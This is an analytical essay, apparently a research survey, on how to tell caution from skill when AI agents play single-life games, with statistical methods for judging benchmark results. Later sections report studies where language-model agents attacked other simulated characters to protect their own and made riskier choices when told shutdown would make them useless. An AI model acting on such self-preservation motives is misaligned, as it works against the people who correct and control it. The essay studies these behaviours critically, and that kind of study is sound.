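| Claude Opus 4.8 | 700 | 730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 680 | 800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 570 | 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 210 | 120 |

Only Opus 5.5 showed a reliable improvement. It must have learned something that applied to new dungeons, but the score can't show whether it became more careful, better at fighting or better at finding points. By the last five batches, its notes drew on at least 360 earlier games.

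The next player may not use a saved lesson. In chess, Singh and colleagues found that the least-improved agents often had a relevant note or tool but ignored it, much like the NetHack models that ate food they knew was rotten. Bad lessons can also persist. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go until the final update, when it made a faulty tool and its results fell sharply.

### Rewriting the player between runs

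A coding agent can turn its experience into a complete game-playing program. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave agents an unpublished roguelike and an empty file, and let them experiment for as long as they liked. Each finished program then played 80 unseen seeds without further help from the model. GPT-6 Astra's programs won 97.9% of these games. When models had to write a program in one attempt, without playing, the best group won at most 27% on average.

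The final test is close to single-life play because the program has not practised on any of the seeds. Any caution in the test comes from rules in the code, as it did with AutoAscend, and is little evidence of how the coding agent would play if it had a single life itself.

Learning from a loss also depends on finding its cause. In a version of *Civilization*, one agent lost five newly built groups of settlers and blamed enemy attacks. It built escorts, which didn't help. The agent then learned from a game log that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food, so it changed its program to require a food surplus first. The next settlers survived, although the finished program won only 2 of its 16 test games.

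In 65 of the 91 roguelike sessions that agents ended themselves, the agent last checked its finished program only on game seeds it had already used. Huang and Xiao paused some sessions and continued each one twice, once with the old test seeds and once with new ones. For Claude Fable 5, the new seeds led to a better program in all nine completed pairs, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. A second experiment with Claude Opus 5 showed no clear benefit, perhaps because most of its programs were already nearly perfect.

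### Practice at Earthborne Rangers

*Earthborne Rangers* is a little-known card game about exploring a wilderness, so models can't rely much on advice from their training. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck therefore serves as health, time and resources.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported no clear improvement over 10 or 30 playthroughs, even though models could take notes. The models often chased objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that would tire them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A guide written by an experienced player raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, so poor notes were not the only problem.

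Newer models improve with practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's results in two scored games with and without eight practice games beforehand. As of October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

These gains don't necessarily mean that the models managed fatigue better. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped when it found a card that lets players avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card, and Epoch AI considered this legitimate, but it banned the card so that the test would measure the skills players could bypass with it. The practice games are also poor evidence of caution. They don't count towards the score, so a sensible player should take risks in them if it can learn more that way.

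### What a single-life report must state

For a result to count as single-life play, the player must face a game it hasn't already explored and be unable to withdraw a move after seeing the outcome. A report should therefore state:

- whether the player or its harness could save, copy or restore the game
- whether the player knew the seed, could predict the random numbers, or had played the same dungeon before
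- how many runs it started, including abandoned ones, and how the researchers chose which to report
- which notes, programs or training it brought from earlier runs, and how many runs they came from
- whether anyone helped during the run or changed the harness between runs.

Kenny covers the number of runs well for GPT-6 Astra's NetHack win, which came on the third attempt, by letting readers examine all three.

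Reports should also disclose what an agent remembers within a run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games when the harness kept only the notes the model chose to write, and 98.6% when the harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Both scores were at maximum reasoning effort. ARC Prize labels the two conditions separately so that readers don't mistake a change in memory for a change in the model.

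Experience from earlier lives needn't disqualify a result, since human experts have usually lost many characters too. The late games in the study by Singh and colleagues can count as single lives played by an experienced agent, but the later runs in a *PRO-LONG* lifetime can't, because the player has already explored part of the dungeon. A test of how an agent handles unfamiliar dangers would have to exclude notes from earlier runs, and would preferably use a game that isn't in the agent's training data.

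## Telling caution from skill in the results

Even a run that meets every condition for single-life play may not show whether the agent was careful or just good at fighting. Suppose two agents play a dungeon game with a time limit and score one point for each level they survive. Agent A goes straight down and survives each level with probability 0.7. Agent B prepares before every staircase and survives each level with probability 0.9, but has time for only five levels.

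| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Median score | 1 | 5 |
| Average best score in 20 runs | 9.6 | 5 |
| Runs that end in death | Nearly all | 41% |

A's average is 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + …, which equals 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. B's average is 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁵. The chance that A survives level k in at least one of 20 runs is 1 − (1 − 0.7^k)^20, and adding these chances over all levels gives an expected best result of about 9.6. B will almost certainly reach its maximum of five levels at least once in 20 runs.

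Scoring agents by their best run therefore favours the reckless one. Agent A moves ahead when each agent is scored on the best of four runs, because its early deaths no longer count. *PRO-LONG* uses the best score over a series of runs for NetHack, and that measure has this bias.

The average is fairer, but it mixes caution with skill. Suppose an expert survives 90% of levels with preparation and 70% without it, while a beginner survives 70% with preparation and 40% without it. Given enough time, an expert who skips preparation and a beginner who prepares would both clear 2.3 levels on average, though only the beginner is being careful.

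Diving is sometimes the right choice. A player who cares only about a prize beyond the tenth level should dive, because A reaches it in about 2.8% of runs and B never does.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, argue that a score supports a claim about an ability only if success requires that ability. They measure the effect of a shortcut by comparing an agent's score with and without it. A tester could check for caution in a similar way by telling an agent to stop resting and retreating. If its score hardly changed, the score would be poor evidence of caution.

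### Hazard and survival curves

The hazard is more informative than a score, but the result depends on whether researchers measure it per turn or per level. Suppose A spends 200 turns on each level and B spends 2,000. A is three times as likely as B to die on a given level, but about 34 times as likely to die on a given turn (roughly 1 in 560 against 1 in 19,000). Resting adds many safe turns, so the hazard per turn favours slow players, and an agent that camps on an easy level could have the lowest hazard per turn.

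The hazard per level avoids this problem, but agents that get deeper meet stronger monsters, so researchers should compare agents on the same levels. In games where the character comes back, they also need to exclude deliberate deaths from the count. Some of the 605 deaths in the Minecraft run were deliberate.

Time limits make the hazard harder to measure, because a hero still alive at the limit might have died soon after. A Kaplan–Meier survival curve handles this by counting each run only while it lasts. Suppose ten heroes enter the first level and two die there. Three of the eight survivors then run out of time, and one of the remaining five dies on the second level. The estimated chance of surviving both levels is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Treating the three unfinished runs as deaths would give 40%, and treating them as successes would give 70%.

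The method assumes that the unfinished runs would have gone about as well as the others. If the slowest runs are also the most careful, the time limit ends many of them before they reach the deeper levels. The results from those levels then come disproportionately from less careful runs, which makes the agent look more likely to die than it is.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs of a patience test, using mostly older language models. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take 1 point and stop, or keep waiting for 2 points at the end. The analysis treated taking the early point like a death. Only 17.6% of agents took it, but about a third of those did so at the very start, which a final success rate would not have shown.

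Bogdanov and colleagues also report the average number of steps survived up to a fixed limit, known as the restricted mean survival time. Over the first five levels of the dungeon example, this average is 1.9 for A and 3.7 for B. This is a fair comparison of survival because both agents have time to get that far.

A death rate that falls from level to level can look like growing caution even when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose half of all dungeons kill the hero on each level with probability 0.5, and the other half with probability 0.1. Then 30% of heroes die on the first level, 24% of those who reach the second die there, and 19% of those who reach the third die there. The rate falls because runs in the dangerous dungeons tend to end first.

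Researchers have had a similar dispute about AI agents on long work tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent's hazard of failure stays constant through a task, but in 2026 Ord concluded that it probably declines. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves behind that conclusion can't establish a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce them.

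Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. In the dungeon example, 70% of heroes survive the first level. If all dungeons were equally dangerous, two heroes sent separately into the same dungeon would both survive that level 49% of the time. With the mixture, both survive 53% of the time, and this higher rate shows that the dungeons differ. In a NetHack test, the agent should therefore play each seed several times, without keeping notes from earlier attempts.

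### Retreats, unused items and avoidable deaths

The health at which an agent retreats is closer to a decision about risk. To measure it, researchers need the hero's health on every turn and a definition of retreat, such as moving away from a monster, healing or praying. They must also include fights in which the hero never retreated, because otherwise an agent that usually fights to the death would be judged only on its few retreats.

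Retreating at low health can reflect skill. An expert who knows that a monster can do at most 4 points of damage per turn can safely fight one more turn with 5 points left, while a beginner might sensibly leave at 15. Singh and colleagues describe a NetHack game in which Claude Opus 5.5 prayed with 3 of its 18 health points left and died, and a later game in which it prayed with 8 of 94 left and was healed. Measured by the share of health remaining, the first prayer was more cautious (17% against 9%).

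Healing and escape items left in the pack at death are also ambiguous. The agent may have saved them too carefully, forgotten them, or not known what they did. It may also have died from a single blow while it still seemed healthy. An empty pack isn't necessarily better, since an agent that drinks a potion after every minor injury will have none left when it needs one.

The number of turns between the first clear danger and the death helps tell caution from skill. A hero who spends ten turns close to death without drinking a known healing potion has probably made a mistake. The measure should cover only heroes who had a useful item and time to use it. Similarly, in their study of NetHack mistakes, Paglieri and colleagues marked a model's behaviour as not applicable if the relevant situation never came up.

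Recorded causes of death also need careful interpretation. Hambro and colleagues report that AutoAscend's hero starved to death in 567 runs in the 2021 NetHack competition. In many more runs, the hero died of something else while unconscious from hunger, so counting only starvation would miss more than half of the deaths in which hunger left the hero helpless.

The most direct of these measures is the share of deaths that a safer available action would have prevented. Singh and colleagues used a strong chess program to grade every move in chess. They had no comparable program for NetHack, so they recorded survival time and cause of death without identifying the best move.

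A tester could approximate a judge by saving the game every few turns and, after a death, going back ten turns and trying each sensible action many times with different random numbers. If attacking led to death in 60% of the replays and climbing the stairs in 5%, climbing was clearly safer. A single successful replay wouldn't be enough, because some moves succeed only by luck. The agent must also have had enough information to choose the safer action.

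An avoidable death may follow a good decision. An agent that takes 100 worthwhile gambles, each with a 1% risk of death, has a 63% chance of dying in one of them. A researcher who looked only at the fatal gamble would find a safer action and might call the gamble a mistake. Researchers should therefore also judge the risky decisions that the agent survived, and compare each risk with what the agent stood to gain.

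### Changing only the cost of death

The strongest test, like the proposed Minecraft comparison, changes only what the agent loses by dying, or what it is told it will lose. The tester then compares the agent's choices in the same saved positions.

With one life, the wounded NetHack hero should accept up to a 55% risk of death to gain 1,100 points by going down instead of climbing the stairs. If a dead hero came back and lost only 100 points, the limit would rise to 1,100 / (1,100 + 100), or about 92%.

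To get the highest average score, an agent facing a 70% risk of death should go down if it can come back after dying, but climb if it has only one life. At a 40% risk it should go down under both rules, and at 95% it should climb under both. A useful test needs positions where the risk falls between the two rules' limits, so that permadeath changes the best choice.

A cautious agent should change its choices in these positions, but one that is only skilled might not, because it can apply the same good fighting habits under both rules. An agent whose choices stay the same could also have missed the new rule, so the tester should ask it in a separate conversation what the rule is and which choice is better.

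An agent that plays more cautiously under permadeath may only be following a hint. The instructions in *PRO-LONG* describe NetHack as a permadeath game and include advice to avoid trading attacks at low health when escape is possible, so some of the caution under them may be obedience. A better test would describe the rules with and without permadeath in equally neutral words and give no advice. It would also vary the size of the loss, since an agent that reacts only to the word "death" might be equally careful however much it stands to lose.

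Agents that can't read instructions need a different version of the test. Researchers could train one agent under both rules, with a signal showing which applies. They could also train a separate copy under each rule, as Park and colleagues did in Crafter, but the copies can then differ in skill as well as caution.

The harness must stay the same too, because if a tester changed it and the penalty for death together, either could explain a change in play. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks with one harness and 55.4% with another. That gap was about twice the spread between six leading models that shared a harness. Cupiał and colleagues saw a similar effect in NetHack when they gave GPT-5 ready-made skills. Zhang and colleagues recommend fixing the harness or testing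 every combination of model and harness.

Comparing whole-run results also requires large samples. In *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language-model player won 3 of 10 games of *Slay the Spire 2* without a library of strategic advice and 6 of 10 with one. If the library had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 37% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between win rates of 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 42 runs in each condition.

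Using the same seeds in both conditions removes some of the variation in difficulty. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) compared programs on 400 shared seeds per character. Its statistical test used only the seeds that one program won and the other lost, so games that were too easy or too hard for both didn't affect the result. Testing from saved positions takes even less work, because a tester can collect many decisions without finishing each game.

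### When the danger changes and the choices do not

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) came close to this design with a game about shared risk. Six players each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, there was a stated chance that a disaster would destroy everyone's remaining units.

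An equal share of the target is 20 units per player. If players care only about average results, the group does best by contributing nothing when the risk of disaster is below 50% and just enough to reach the target when the risk is above 50%. The researchers had six copies of the same model play together and varied the risk from zero to certainty.

Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every positive risk, and four of the five also paid when the risk was zero. Strong risk aversion could explain paying at a low positive risk, but it could not explain paying at zero risk, when the payment protected nobody and left the player with less.

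The researchers then told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average number of units each player paid.

| Model | No risk, original instructions | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
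| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal made most models stop paying, or pay much less, when there was no danger. But only GPT-5.6 Luna paid a little at low risk and a full share at high risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid about as much at 10% risk as at 90%.

Some models behaved this way even though they could identify the better strategy. When asked separately during games with the original instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave correct answers that changed with the risk, but their payments hardly changed. NetHack showed a similar gap between models' knowledge about rotten food and what they ate.

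These results show that a steady habit can look like prudence. A tester who saw only the games at 90% risk might have praised most of the models for protecting the group. The evidence comes from only one game and five models, mostly small or fast versions, with ten games per condition. The researchers also varied the probability of disaster instead of its severity, and each player had to consider what the others would do.

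*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) changed the permanence of death more directly. It put simulated agents that learn to use language into three versions of the same task: one with irreversible death, one that reset the agent's body each round, and one without death. The state of an agent's body influenced its choices slightly more when death was irreversible, by about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second set of agents showed a similar result.

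### Poison, scarce energy and a supposed survival instinct

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested whether language models would protect their own characters without being told to survive. They built a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents gather resources on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and a character with no energy died. Characters could also share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy.

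In one experiment, each model had instructions to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. Some trials had a safe path, but in others the character had to cross poison, and the instructions included a warning that stepping on it meant the character would "die soon". The table gives the share of trials in which the model followed the instruction, and its average progress in the poison trials. Characters that reached the treasure safely scored 14 for progress.

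| Model | Complied, safe path | Complied, poison | Progress, poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% | 6.2 |

The percentages and reported spreads fit six trials per model in each condition. GPT-4o's drop in compliance from six trials to two could therefore be chance. Across all eight models, however, compliance fell from 45 of 48 trials to 31, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The danger clearly changed how some models behaved.

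When there was poison, the models that always complied got less than halfway to the treasure on average, probably because the poison killed their characters. If so, complying achieved nothing, and refusing was the better choice even for an agent that cared mainly about the treasure. The phrase "die soon" left open the chance of reaching the treasure before dying, so the models that complied may have misjudged the danger rather than valued survival less.

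In a second experiment, two adjacent characters had 20 units of energy each, and no other energy was available. GPT-4o attacked the other character in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", its attack rate fell to 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's attack rate fell from 50% to zero in the study's table, but the study's text describes the opposite. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and it shared energy in at least five out of six trials under both sets of instructions.

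Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's response to the extra sentence may reflect a real survival instinct. On this reading, the model fought when it took the threat seriously and stopped when it was told the threat was only a game. They also report similar behavior in early tests that replaced "kill" with milder words.

The experiment's results can be explained without a survival instinct. The instructions gave no goal, but they explained how characters died and described killing others as a way to get energy. A model trained on many survival stories and games could infer that it was supposed to keep its character alive. The extra sentence may then have made the scenario look like a different kind of story, or a friendlier game.

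The sentence also didn't change the consequences of death, since a character without energy died under both sets of instructions. Attacking protected the model's own character by harming another, so a lower attack rate could mean that the model gave less weight to its own character's survival or more weight to the other character. With six trials in each condition, a difference at least as large as GPT-4o's fall from five attacks to one would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

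Later studies explored similar questions in other settings, but they aren't direct replications:

- *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) found that some models committed up to 36 harmful acts per simulation even when resources were abundant, while others committed almost none. Scarcity can't be the only explanation for such behaviour.
- *Survive at All Costs* (2026) added a passage saying that the model would become a useless entity if it were shut down and could no longer fulfil its mission. Risky choices by Qwen3-8B rose from 8.2% to 46.4%, and those by a small Llama model from 4.1% to 9.9%.
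- *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) had five agents share a fishery. Their readiness to sacrifice themselves or others depended on how scarce resources were and on a single sentence of framing.

These studies support the finding that models can protect a character or themselves without being told to. But their behavior changes so much with the wording that a fixed instinct is a less likely explanation, since the text can give them both a motive and a role. Repeating the treasure test with current models, more trials and a character that sometimes comes back to life would separate the effect of permanent death from that of the rest of the story.

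### Whether caution carries over

Caution in a game could predict caution elsewhere if an agent weighed risks the same way in both. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this. Models chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which is worth 10 on average. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens.

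GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly the same answers whether the tokens belonged to itself, a person or another AI. It also stayed close to risk-neutral in most of the realistic scenarios, such as choosing crops or medical treatments. The researchers think newer models often just calculate the average result, and this could carry over from a game to other tasks with clearly stated odds.

Some scenarios came closer to permadeath because the worse outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. Models that were cautious in these scenarios stayed about equally cautious when the researchers reworded the question, but their caution was much less stable when the worse outcome was only a smaller number. An explicit final loss may therefore produce a steadier response, though the researchers tested only a few such cases.

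The same study also gives reasons to doubt that caution transfers. Four leading models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose from 10 dollars to 10 million. Claude Opus 5, for example, would give up about 5% of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk when the stakes were lowest, and about 15% when they were highest. It was also more cautious with a person's tokens than with its own. A model that takes risks with its game character might therefore be more careful with someone's savings.

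The choices were also much simpler than playing a game. Every gamble had even odds, while a long NetHack run depends on noticing and avoiding many small risks. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does when it acts on its own. In the shared-risk game, several models gave the right answers but still played the same way, which supports that warning.

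Knowing it is playing a game may make an agent bolder or more careful. Losing a character harms nobody, so an agent can reasonably take risks in a game that it would avoid with a company's only copy of its records. An agent may also play carefully because NetHack guides recommend it, yet be careless with those records. In the token tests, linking the tokens to money, computing power or changes in an AI's behavior produced 20 clear shifts, 18 of them toward more caution. The tests don't show whether the models believed the consequences were real.

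To test directly whether caution in games carries over to other tasks, researchers could measure how much more careful each model becomes when a game character has only one life, and how much more careful it becomes when files have no backup. They would need to match the models' skill at both tasks and test many models. With only eight, the correlation between the two changes would have to be above about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance.
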